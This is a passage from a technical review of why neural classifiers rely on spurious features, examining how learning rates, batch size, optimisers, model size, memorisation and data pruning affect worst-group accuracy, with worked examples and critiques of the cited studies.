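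How a network is trained can greatly change how much it relies on the spurious feature. Barsbey and colleagues trained several architectures on several datasets at different learning rates. Usually, between 2.5% and 10% of the training examples went against the correlation. They generally kept the learning rate constant within each run and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. They measured accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature was independent of the label.

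Higher learning rates gave higher accuracy on these tests until training became unstable. On a ten-class version of Colored MNIST, accuracy at the best and worst learning rates differed by about 4 percentage points for a fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Across all the experiments, the choice of learning rate changed accuracy by up to about 50 points. Higher learning rates also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds when fine-tuning a pretrained transformer.

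Their explanation starts from a network that has learned the spurious feature first. Large steps make its outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong on minority examples. These examples then dominate the loss and push the network towards the core feature.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a classifier uses only the spurious feature, 2.5% of the examples are in the minority group, and the margin is $k$ for majority examples and $-k$ for minority ones. With the logistic loss, the minority group accounts for 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. Its share of the gradient with respect to the outputs, which matters more for the updates, rises from 7% to 79%.

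The two groups' pushes balance at $k = \ln 39$, or about 3.7, which is the equilibrium margin from the XOR model. With very small steps, such a classifier would settle at that point. Large steps can overshoot it, which temporarily gives the minority group more influence than it would ever have with small steps. This calculation supports the explanation, but it describes only the spurious part of the network and doesn't show that the core feature will replace the spurious one.

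The experimental evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Test accuracy was strongly correlated with the largest share of a batch's loss that minority examples contributed at any point in training. But the learning rate affects both, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Barsbey and colleagues also prove that large outputs concentrate the gradient on the part of the network that uses the spurious feature, but the proof assumes that the part that uses the core feature has already settled, which is close to assuming the favourable outcome.

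Barsbey and colleagues also tested Puli and colleagues' suggestion that high learning rates help by keeping margins more uniform. They divided the average majority loss by the average minority loss, which would give 1 if the losses were equal. On Colored MNIST, the ratio was 0.0039 at a low learning rate and 0.0034 at a high one. On the images with two digits, it was 0.0095 at a low rate and 0.0000074 at a high one. Losses were therefore more even at low learning rates, contrary to the suggestion, although the difference on Colored MNIST is small.

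### Do small batches help?

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch of examples, while full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set. Li and colleagues argue that this randomness favours the core feature. They use evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how strategies spread through a population when more successful ones gain followers.

In this model, the training examples are players in a game. An example's strategy is whether its gradient mainly trains the part of the network that uses the core feature or the part that uses the shortcut. Its payoff is the reduction in its own loss. More examples adopt the strategy with the higher payoff, and a few switch at random.

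Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how much training the core and shortcut parts have received, and let $\gamma$ measure how much they interfere with each other. The payoffs are

| | Update trains the core part | Update trains the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| Example follows the core strategy | $1 + \gamma w_2 - w_1$ | $-\gamma(1 + \gamma w_2 - w_1)$ |
| Example follows the shortcut strategy | $\gamma(1 - w_2 - \gamma w_1)$ | $1 - w_2 - \gamma w_1$ |

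Suppose the network has mostly learned the shortcut, with $w_1 = 0.02$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, and $\gamma = 0.5$. If every example follows the core strategy, each gets a payoff of 1.18. If every example follows the shortcut strategy, each gets only 0.59, because the shortcut has less loss left to remove. But if the examples are evenly split and the update averages over all of them, the shortcut strategy has the higher payoff, 0.44 compared with 0.30 for the core strategy. The core strategy has the higher payoff only when over 57% of the examples already follow it.

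Li and colleagues prove that, under full-batch training, all examples end up with the shortcut strategy as training time grows without limit and random switches become very rare. The proof requires the shortcut's lead over the core feature to stay small (the printed theorem swaps the two by mistake). With random batches and a large enough dataset, all examples end up with the core strategy instead.

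The payoffs suggest that batches reverse the result because the examples that follow the core strategy can happen to fill a whole batch. They then get the full payoff of 1.18, however few of them there are in the dataset. With a batch size of 10, ten such examples are enough, whereas full-batch training would need them to make up 57% of the dataset.

However, this can take an extremely long time. With 1,000 examples in batches of 10, the probability that ten particular examples land in the same batch in a given pass through the data is about $4 \times 10^{-22}$. A theorem about unlimited training time may therefore have little bearing on a network that trains for a few hundred passes.

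The model also depends on strong assumptions. It uses squared loss and one feature of each kind, and it assumes that separate subnetworks for the two features have formed early in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their random groups don't correspond exactly to real batches, because the groups divide a weighted count of examples instead of the examples themselves.

They tested the assumption that the subnetworks are separate on Colored MNIST by retraining only the last layer, once to predict the digit and once to predict the colour. Of the 32 neurons, the digit classifier used three and the colour classifier used a different one. This agrees with the XOR simulations, where the groups of neurons were also separate. But the retraining included a penalty that favours using few neurons, which makes a clean separation more likely.

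In their experiments, classifiers also relied less on colour when trained with smaller batches, and more when random noise was added to the images. Test accuracy was 97.10% with full-batch training and 98.06% with batches of 128, but the test set had the same correlation as the training set, so this difference is weak evidence that smaller batches reduce reliance on colour. The gradients of individual examples are better evidence, because they separated mainly by colour after full-batch training and by digit class after small-batch training.

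The XOR theorem shows that random batches don't guarantee a good outcome. Its network is trained with stochastic gradient descent and still has almost no accuracy on the minority group after the stated amount of training. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the XOR theorem uses very large batches, logistic loss and limited training time, whereas the game-theoretic result concerns squared loss and unlimited time.

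Smaller batches and larger learning rates both make training noisier, so noise could explain the benefit of both. The explanation based on confident errors requires large steps but no randomness. Training with full batches and a high learning rate would help distinguish the two explanations. If reliance on the spurious feature still fell, random batches couldn't be the reason.

### Adam and SGD

The Adam optimiser divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This could help a feature that receives only small gradients. In the earlier example with feature values of ±3 and ±1, the weak feature supplies 10% of the margin under plain gradient descent. If Adam moved both weights at the same speed, the weak feature would supply 25%, which is still less than the strong feature.

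Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that two-layer networks trained with gradient descent learned a linear boundary on a task with Gaussian data, while those trained with Adam learned a nonlinear boundary closer to the best possible classifier. Adam also generalised better than SGD on several datasets with spurious correlations.

Other results suggest the advantage is not universal. Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with several variants of SGD. They rotated their synthetic data at random, so that each input coordinate mixed all the features. Adam adjusts each weight's step separately, so it may be less able to speed up the learning of a weak feature when no single weight corresponds to it. Puli and colleagues trained their ERM models with Adam, and the models still did poorly on minority groups.

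Barsbey and colleagues report that higher learning rates help with Adam in much the same way as with SGD. Comparing the two optimisers fairly therefore requires tuning the learning rate for each. Otherwise, an effect of the learning rate could be mistaken for an effect of the optimiser.

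## Why can larger models do worse on minority groups?

A network that sees the same training examples many times can use the spurious feature for the majority group and memorise the minority examples one by one. It then has perfect training accuracy without learning to rely on the core feature. Memorising takes spare capacity, so a larger model may do worse on new minority examples than a smaller one.

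Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). A model is overparameterised when it is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example. For CelebA, they trained ResNet-10 networks with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, turned the output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and fitted a linear classifier to those. They also generated a synthetic dataset.

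Most of these models minimised a reweighted loss, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that every group counts equally. The table gives worst-group test errors:

| Dataset | Reweighted loss, best model | Reweighted loss, large models | Ordinary ERM, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more | about 44% |
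| Synthetic | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

Small models did best on the smallest groups. The best width on CelebA was 1, and the best number of random features on Waterbirds was 90. Both models misclassified some training examples, with worst-group training errors of 12.4% and 17.7% respectively. The large models had no training errors and a lower average test error, but they did much worse on the smallest groups.

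Under ordinary ERM, the worst-group error was high at every model size. The experiments therefore show that larger models lose the benefit of reweighting, not that they harm the minority group in general. The weights determine which errors a small model makes because it can't fit every example. But a large model can bring every example's loss close to zero whatever the weights are, and reweighting doesn't change the max-margin solution.

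### What does memorising cost?

The synthetic dataset has 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority group. Every example has 100 core inputs, each equal to the label plus noise of variance 100, and 100 spurious inputs, each equal to the spurious attribute plus noise of variance 1. Averaging the core inputs reduces the noise variance only to 1, so even the best classifier that uses only core inputs gets about 16% of new examples wrong.

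The harm from model size depended on both the size of the majority group and the noise in the core inputs. With equal group sizes, large models did better on the worst group than any small one. When the spurious inputs were noisier than the core ones, large models no longer did worse than small ones. The harm also disappeared when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious inputs with noise centred on zero.

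The proof uses a simpler model with one core input, one spurious input and $N$ pure noise inputs, whose variances sum to $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. If $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, a linear classifier can use one example's noise to raise that example's margin with almost no effect on the others, as in the noise model of Puli and colleagues. Raising a margin by $\delta$ this way adds about $\delta^2/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared weight norm.

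Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 of them in the minority group, and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 = 1$. The spurious feature has no noise and the core feature has a noise variance of 1. Compare two ways of giving every example a margin of at least 1:

- **Spurious feature and noise.** A spurious weight of 1 gives majority examples a margin of 1 and minority examples a margin of −1. Memorising the ten minority examples raises each margin by 2 and adds 4 to the squared norm each time, for a total of $1 + 10 \times 4 = 41$.
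- **Core feature and noise.** The best core weight is about 0.67, which leaves about 69% of all examples with a margin below 1. Making up the difference through their noise brings the squared norm to about 460.

The max-margin classifier can combine all three kinds of input. Here it puts a weight of about 0.2 on the core feature and about 1 on the spurious one, so it misclassifies nearly every new minority example.

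Using the spurious feature alone requires a smaller norm than using the core feature alone until the minority share reaches about 13%. The comparison also depends on the core noise. If its standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 1, the core feature needs a squared norm of only about 5, and using the spurious feature no longer gives a smaller norm.

The theorem of Sagawa and colleagues makes this precise under much stricter conditions. Let $n_{\text{maj}}$ and $n_{\min}$ be the numbers of majority and minority examples, and $p_{\text{maj}}$ the majority share. The conditions are

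$$\begin{gathered}
p_{\text{maj}} \ge 1 - \tfrac{1}{2001}, \qquad n_{\min} \ge 100, \qquad \sigma_{\text{core}}^2 \ge 1,\\
\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2 \le \frac{1}{16\ln(100\,n_{\text{maj}})}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2 \le \frac{n_{\text{maj}}}{600^2}
\end{gathered}$$

For large enough $N$, the max-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, with high probability. Without the noise inputs, reweighted logistic regression has a worst-group error below one quarter when $p_{\text{maj}} = 1 - 1/2001$, $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2 = 1$, the spurious feature is noiseless, and there is unlimited data.

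The smallest dataset that meets the theorem's conditions has 100 minority and 200,000 majority examples, and the noise in its spurious feature has a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The theorem proves that spare capacity can cause the failure, but it does not predict when the failure begins on a dataset like Waterbirds, where 5% of the images are in the minority group.

### How does this differ from geometric skew?

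Both explanations depend on the preference for a small weight norm. But geometric skew doesn't require the capacity to memorise, and can arise even when the core feature classifies every example correctly. In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the core feature misclassifies some examples in both groups, so their data don't meet the first condition for an easy-to-learn task. The errors on new examples also differ, because a classifier that has memorised the minority group may misclassify even easily recognised minority examples.

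More data may also affect geometric skew and memorisation differently. Geometric skew can fade once the minority group contains enough hard examples, whatever its share of the data. In the memorisation model, both squared norms grow roughly in proportion to the dataset, so collecting more data with the same minority share doesn't help if the model's capacity grows too.

### Does memorisation require a noisy core feature?

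The linear model of Puli and colleagues already suggests that it doesn't, because the core feature in that model equals the label. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the role of memorisation in a similar model by adding and removing the noise inputs.

In one example, the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training data and was five times as large as the core feature. Without noise inputs, the classifier learned the spurious feature first. The remaining losses on minority examples then pushed it towards the core feature, and it did well on new examples from both groups. With noise inputs, the classifier used the noise to fit the minority examples, so their losses no longer pushed it to learn the core feature.

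They also prove a limiting result for a linear model as the dataset grows and the penalty on the weights shrinks. With negligible noise inputs, test accuracy tends to 1. With enough noise inputs and a large enough spurious feature, the model predicts whatever label the spurious feature indicates on nearly every new example. (The first result can hold only if the core feature itself has negligible noise, since otherwise the two classes overlap.)

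On Waterbirds, Bayat and colleagues estimated how much a network's prediction on each training image depended on having trained on that image. Under ERM, the dependence was greater for minority images, as the memorisation account predicts. This result doesn't prove that memorising those images caused the failure, because removing any unusual example from the training set is likely to affect the network's prediction on that example.

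They then adjusted the loss so that an image counted for more if networks that had not trained on it got it wrong. Without any group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA. But an existing method that uses the same kind of held-out mistakes to infer the groups reached 88.1% and 89.1%. Much of the gain may therefore come from finding the minority examples, whether or not memorisation was the original problem.

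Bombari and Mondelli show that spare capacity can also create reliance on spurious features in linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the data need not have groups. They measure this reliance by replacing an example's core features with those of an unrelated example and computing the covariance between the model's new output and the original label. With more examples than input features and no penalty on the weights, this covariance is zero on average over the label noise. Adding a ridge penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the squared weight norm, makes the covariance positive when the core and spurious features are positively correlated, because spreading weight across correlated features lowers the norm.

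Their formula replaces $\lambda$ with an effective penalty $\tau$, which solves

$$\lambda = \tau\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \frac{s_j}{s_j + \tau}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix. When there are more inputs than examples, $\tau$ stays positive even as $\lambda$ goes to zero. For example, suppose every core input has a spurious partner with a correlation of 0.8, all inputs have variance 1, and there are twice as many inputs as examples. Then $\tau$ is 0.6, and the fitted model on average gives each core input half of its true weight and gives its spurious partner a quarter of that true weight.

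This seems to conflict with a finding of Sagawa and colleagues, who improved the worst-group accuracy of large reweighted models with a strong penalty on the weights. The penalty stopped the models from fitting every training example, so the reweighting could take effect again. It didn't fix the poor worst-group accuracy of models trained with ordinary ERM. Whether a weight penalty reduces reliance on the spurious feature therefore depends on the loss it is used with.

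### Is size itself to blame?

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained models of different widths and depths with ordinary ERM. They trained several image networks on Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words are the spurious feature because they often appear in contradictions.

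Larger models didn't have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Size made little difference for networks trained from scratch. Larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI but not on CelebA. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained ResNet-18 with a pretrained ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error by about 18%.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of loss, since Sagawa and colleagues also found no clear harm from size under ERM. The improvement on Waterbirds still needs explaining, because their ERM models did not improve with size on that dataset. In their Waterbirds experiment, they kept the pretrained network fixed and increased only the number of random features, which gave the classifier more ways to fit individual images but no new information about the birds. A larger pretrained network may recognise birds better, which could outweigh its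 greater capacity to memorise. Parameter count alone therefore predicts worst-group accuracy poorly.

When a large model does badly on minority groups, the problem may lie only in its final classification layer. Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, show that this is where the bias against small groups lies in certain settings. They correct it after training, either by refitting that layer or by moving the decision threshold. With such a correction, larger models could do better both on average and on the worst group. Le and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Spuriousity*, report that a fully trained network contains a smaller subnetwork that uses only core features. So a large network can memorise exceptions and still have learned useful core features. The linear model in Sagawa and colleagues' proof can't show this, because it receives the core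 feature as an input rather than learning it.

### Which examples create the reliance?

If a classifier uses the spurious feature to avoid memorising examples with difficult core features, a few difficult examples could matter more than many easy ones. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, tested this on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on the unaltered images and used its errors early in training to rank the images by difficulty. Next, they drew a line through 100 images of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set). At test time, they drew the same line on every image of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class.

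When the 100 training images were the easiest ones, the network made almost none of these mistakes. It responded to the line early on but learned to ignore it. When the training images were the hardest ones, it misclassified nearly all the test images. Both cases had the same number of lines, so the frequency of the spurious feature can't explain the difference.

This agrees with the cost argument but tests only half of it, because no other class had the line in training, so there were no minority examples to memorise. Geometric skew also predicts that difficult majority examples matter most. In the two-feature example, removing all majority animals with a core distance below 4 would reduce the spurious weight from 0.3 to 0.

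Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern with photographs. They trained a classifier to recognise gender in CelebA, with glasses on 10% of the men and none of the women. Removing the hardest tenth of the images of men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the images of men with glasses, starting with the easiest, made no difference. *Better than Balancing* also reports that removing the training examples that most increase a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature can make it more robust.

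When the spurious feature was as rare as the glasses, Mulchandani and Kim could remove the hardest images in each class without knowing which ones contained the feature. This wouldn't work on Waterbirds, because the background makes even unusual birds easy to classify when it matches the label. The hardest images there are mostly from minority groups, and those are the ones worth keeping. For such datasets, they used group labels and removed hard images only from the groups with the spurious feature.

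Pruning difficult examples from the majority groups raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.8% to 81.1% on MultiNLI. But the pruning also made the groups more equal in size, and the Waterbirds experiment equalised the two classes as well, so the gains can't all be credited to removing difficult examples. The comparison between easy and hard images of men with glasses is better evidence for the effect of removing them.

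### Can memorisation scores find these examples?

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, by Fazla and Hashemi, tries to measure the difficulty of the two features separately, without group labels:

1. Train a network that gives more weight to examples with low losses after each pass through the data, so that it concentrates on the spurious feature.
2. Keep that network fixed and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to its outputs. The second network gains little from learning what the first already predicts, so it has to learn the core feature.
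3. Give each example two scores, equal to its average loss over the training of each network. Average loss is a cheap substitute for a memorisation score, which measures how much the prediction on an example depends on having trained on it.
4. Select examples that the first network finds difficult, which are probably minority examples. Fill the remaining places from the other examples, using the second score.

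For large subsets, the last step selects the examples with the easiest core features, which avoids the harmful examples that Mulchandani and Kim identified. For small subsets, it samples from every level of difficulty to keep the data varied.

Fazla and Hashemi then trained an ordinary classifier on the selected 10% of each dataset. They compared it with classifiers trained on all the data, on a random 10% balanced with the help of group labels, and on the 10% that a standard difficulty score ranked as easiest. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs for the subsets:

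| Dataset | All data | 10%, two scores | 10%, random and balanced | 10%, easiest by standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 39.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% | 53.5% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 84.3% | 84.0% | 35.6% |

The last column confirms that a single difficulty score can work very badly when the correlation is strong, because the easiest examples are mostly majority ones. The comparison with balanced random subsets is more informative about the mechanism. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, so a subset that included all 240 minority images would be half minority. Choosing the other images by core difficulty was no better than choosing them at random on Waterbirds, and barely better on UrbanCars-B.

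The two scores did better on Colored MNIST and MetaShift, by about 12 and 9 percentage points, but the balanced random subsets had a standard deviation of almost 14 points on Colored MNIST. The results are good evidence that the method can find minority examples without labels, but weaker evidence that difficult majority examples cause the reliance. A more direct test of the cause would be to train on balanced subsets with only easy or only difficult core features and the same number of examples in each group.

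## Which failures appear when features shift, depend on each other or mix?

Geometric and statistical skew can cause failures even in an easy-to-learn task. Other failures appear when a task breaks one of the five conditions. Noisy core features break the first condition. Nagarajan and colleagues give a small example for each of the other four in an appendix. Only one of these four examples requires a correlation between the spurious feature and the label.

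### Core features that move towards the boundary

The second condition requires the core features to have the same distribution in every environment. Suppose a single core feature determines the label, and an animal is a cow if the feature's value is above −0.5 and a camel otherwise. In training, cows are at 2 or 3 and camels at −2 or −3, so the max-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway, at 0. At test time, cows are at −0.4 and camels at −0.6, so the classifier labels every animal a camel.

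In this example, the classifier fails because the training data don't show where the true boundary lies between −2 and 2. It can't be relying on a spurious feature, because the example contains none.

On real images, this failure can look like reliance on the background, because a new location may have both new scenery and animals that are harder to see. Testing the same animals on different backgrounds would separate the two causes.

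### Backgrounds that depend on the animal

The third condition requires the spurious feature to be independent of the core features among animals of the same class. In the example that breaks it, the two features always add up to 1 for cows and −1 for camels. A version with only two background values, +0.8 for grass and −0.8 for sand, has these four kinds of animal:

| Animal | Core feature | Background |
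|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Cow on sand | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| Camel on sand | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Camel on grass | −1.8 | +0.8 |

The core feature is enough to separate the classes because it is positive for every cow and negative for every camel. But a classifier that used only this feature would need a weight of 5 to give the animals at 0.2 and −0.2 a margin of 1. The max-margin classifier instead puts a weight of 1 on each feature, for a norm of only 1.41. The training data contained cows with a core value of 0.2 and cows on sand, but no cows on sand with a core value that low. If one appears later, its score is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$, and the classifier labels it a camel.

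As in geometric skew, the nearest minority animal is further from the boundary than the nearest majority animal. But here the gap is part of the training distribution, so more data from that distribution won't help.

The group sizes don't affect the max-margin classifier either. If all four kinds of animal were equally common, the background would be uncorrelated with the label, but the classifier would still give it as much weight as the core feature.

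### Many weak features that add up to a strong one

The fourth condition allows only one spurious feature, with two values. Suppose instead that there are $D$ spurious features, each equal to +1 or −1, and that each matches the label with probability greater than $(1+c)/2$, independently of the others. With $c = 0.1$, a single feature is right just over 55% of the time, but a majority vote of thousands of them is almost always right.

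A max-margin classifier benefits from such a vote even when a core feature already equals the label. If the spurious weights are equal and have a total norm of 1, they give an average margin of more than $c\sqrt{D}$, while a core weight of 1 gives a margin of only 1. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that for large enough $D$, with high probability,

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{sp}}\|}{w_{\text{core}}} \ge \frac{c\sqrt{D}}{2}$$

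With $c = 0.1$ and 10,000 spurious features, the norm of the spurious weights is at least five times the core weight.

Their condition for "large enough" appears to contain a mistake. For $n$ training examples and a failure probability of $\delta$, they require $D \ge \frac{1}{2c}\sqrt{2\ln(n/\delta)}$. With $c = 0.1$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this gives only 24 features. If each is right 55% of the time, their vote gets about 30% of examples wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely a sum of independent variables is to be far from its average, gives $D \ge \frac{8}{c^2}\ln(n/\delta)$, or about 9,200 features. The conclusion still holds with this larger number.

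They also tested a network on MNIST digits in two classes. They added a second channel to each image, in which every pixel was either 0 or 0.1. Each pixel matched the label with a probability of 55% in one training environment and 60% in the other. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so counting the pixels set to 0.1 in this channel would identify the class more than 99.7% of the time, even in the 55% environment. At test time, every pixel matched the wrong class, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.

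The result shows that the network used the pixels, but the test was extreme. In training, the pixel vote favoured the correct class by an average of 10 or 20 percentage points, while at test time it favoured the wrong class by 100 points. The reversed signal was five to ten times as strong as the original, so even a network that relied only slightly on the pixels could fail.

### Core and spurious features in the same input

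The fifth condition requires the classifier to receive the core and spurious features separately. Suppose it instead receives $x_{\text{core}}$ and the sum $x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, where $x_{\text{core}}$ equals the label and $x_{\text{sp}}$ is either −0.5 or 0.5. The sum always has the same sign as the label, so the classifier can label every training example correctly from either input alone.

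The max-margin classifier puts a weight of 0.8 on the first input and 0.4 on the second. This shortens the weight vector from 1 to 0.89, compared with using the first input alone. Written in terms of the original features, the score is

$$0.8\,x_{\text{core}} + 0.4\,(x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}) = 1.2\,x_{\text{core}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$$

The classifier therefore mislabels a cow if $x_{\text{sp}}$ falls below −3. It would learn the same weights even if $x_{\text{sp}}$ were uncorrelated with the label. If the features were separate inputs, these would be the four points from earlier, where the max-margin classifier gives the spurious feature no weight.

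Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same effect in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They added a line of fixed brightness to the third colour channel of every training image, whatever its class. They then rescaled the channel to keep its values between 0 and 1, which reduced the photograph's contrast in that channel to a ninth of the original. When they made the line brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might, accuracy dropped by at least about 27 percentage points.

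To test whether the line's unfamiliarity alone caused the drop in accuracy, they erased the photograph from the third channel and left only the line. The line was just as unfamiliar as before, but changing its brightness had no effect on accuracy, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the drop. This result suggests that the network used the faint photograph and couldn't separate it from the line. It doesn't show whether the line has to cover part of the photograph to lower accuracy or only has to be in a channel that the network uses.

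Two further results fit this explanation. Adding Gaussian noise at test time didn't cause the failure, presumably because random noise rarely lines up with the network's learned weights. Training on a mixture of images with vertical lines and images with horizontal lines made the network more robust.

### Tinted cats and dogs

In another experiment, colour and label were independent, but the failure did involve a correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues took photographs of cats and dogs, copied the red channel into both green and blue, and then set red to zero. Bluish images had 95% of their brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green one, and greenish images had the reverse. The tint was chosen at random, so cats were no more likely than dogs to be bluish. Only 0.1% of the 18,000 training images, about 18, were greenish. On a test set of greenish images, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by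 about 20 percentage points or more.

Comparing the sum of the two channels with their difference shows where the correlation comes from. The sum is the same photograph whatever the tint, so it is a core feature. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9 times the photograph in a bluish image and −0.9 times the photograph in a greenish one. (The appendix gives factors twice as large, but the size doesn't affect the argument.) Any set of weights that separates cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, when applied to the difference, therefore gives the right answer for bluish images and the wrong answer for greenish ones.

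The output of those weights is therefore a spurious feature. It agrees with the label in the bluish images, which make up 99.9% of the training set and form the majority group, and disagrees in the greenish ones, which form the minority group.

A linear example shows the effect on the margin by replacing each photograph with a single number, +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. If all the training images are bluish, the max-margin classifier puts a weight of about 1.05 on blue and 0.06 on green, and a greenish cat has a margin of only 0.1 instead of 1. Adding one greenish image to the training set changes both weights to 1, so the classifier ignores the tint. But real photographs vary in difficulty, and 18 greenish images are unlikely to include many of the hardest ones, which results in geometric skew.

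The failure became less severe when 10% of the training images were greenish. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the minority group has to be so small because this spurious feature is weak. Telling cats from dogs by the difference between the channels is harder than telling red digits from green ones in Colored MNIST. The feature also depends on the photograph, since an animal that is hard to recognise in the sum of the channels is as hard to recognise in their difference. The task therefore breaks the third condition too, although Nagarajan and colleagues informally treat the task as easy to learn.

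The network might also have failed simply because it had rarely seen the greenish tint, which appeared in only 18 images. In a similar experiment on MNIST, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on digits that were brighter in the first of two channels, then tested it on digits that appeared only in the second. Its accuracy dropped, but a network trained on digits with equal brightness in both channels was robust to the same change, even though it had never seen a digit in the second channel alone.

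### Networks that learn an uncorrelated background

If a line can do harm without being correlated with the label, removing correlations may not be enough. Earlier work had suggested that careful data augmentation and class balancing could close the gap between familiar and out-of-distribution data by removing the two skews. Lynch and colleagues still found a gap after removing the correlations they could identify, which is evidence against this. An unnoticed correlation could have caused that gap, but so could a shared input like the colour channel or harder core features in the test data.

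Another possible cause is the feature contamination that Zhang and colleagues describe, which requires neither a correlation nor a shared input. In their model, each input is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\,z_j\,\mathbf{m}_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\,\mathbf{m}_j$$

The vectors $\mathbf{m}_j$ are perpendicular, so a linear map could separate the core features from the background ones. The strengths $z_j$ are independent and lie between 0 and 1 in training. At test time, the background strengths lie between −1 and 0, and the core strengths keep their training distribution.

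Consider a hidden neuron whose output counts in favour of "cow". While the examples still have positive loss, the push on its weight for background feature $j$ is roughly proportional to

$$\bar z_j \left[P(\text{active} \mid \text{cow}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{camel})\right]$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average strength. The bracket is zero in a linear network but close to 1 for a ReLU neuron that has learned to detect cows. The neurons that detect camels get the same push, so both kinds end up with positive background weights.

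For a simple example, take one neuron for each class, one core feature and one background feature:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_{\text{core}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{bg}}) - \max(0,\; -x_{\text{core}} + 0.5\,x_{\text{bg}})$$

A cow with $x_{\text{core}} = 1$ gets a score of 1.5 when the background is +1 and 0.5 when it is −1. The camel neuron is inactive in both cases, so it can't cancel the background's effect on the cow neuron. Without the ReLUs, the two background terms would cancel and the score would always be 2.

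The main theorem covers two-layer networks with many features, trained on new examples at every step with the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Even with a penalty on the weights, after enough steps the training loss tends to zero as the number of features grows, while the test loss stays constant up to logarithmic factors.

Contamination makes predictions less confident, but the theorem is about loss and doesn't establish how many predictions become wrong. In the two-neuron example, the change in background raises the hinge loss from 0 to 0.5, yet the network still labels the cow correctly.

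In simulations with 32 core and 32 background features, the ReLU network had a low training loss but a high test loss, while the linear network did well on both. The high test loss also appeared with other activation functions, with the AdamW optimiser and with core features that no linear classifier could use. Zhang and colleagues also added a red border to CIFAR-10 images, independently of the label, and visualised the features a ResNet learned from them. These differed clearly in colour from the features of a network trained on the original images, so the ResNet had learned something about the border. The visualisations don't show whether this would reduce its accuracy.

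### Can contamination explain failures on real images?

To connect the theory with practice, Zhang and colleagues used distillation. The teacher was usually CLIP, a pretrained image model that performs well under distribution shifts. They trained a student with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's internal representation of each training image. They then fitted a linear classifier to each model's representations. If poor representations were the only cause of failure, copying good ones should fix it.

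The table shows some of the results. The figures are accuracies, except for iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset. Its figures are macro F1 scores, which give every species equal weight. The shifted ImageNet figures are averages over five test sets.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher, familiar data | Student, familiar data | Teacher, shifted data | Student, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
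| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |
| Camelyon17, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| DomainNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 77.9% | 82.6% | 64.8% |
| iWildCam, pretrained ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 13.8 |

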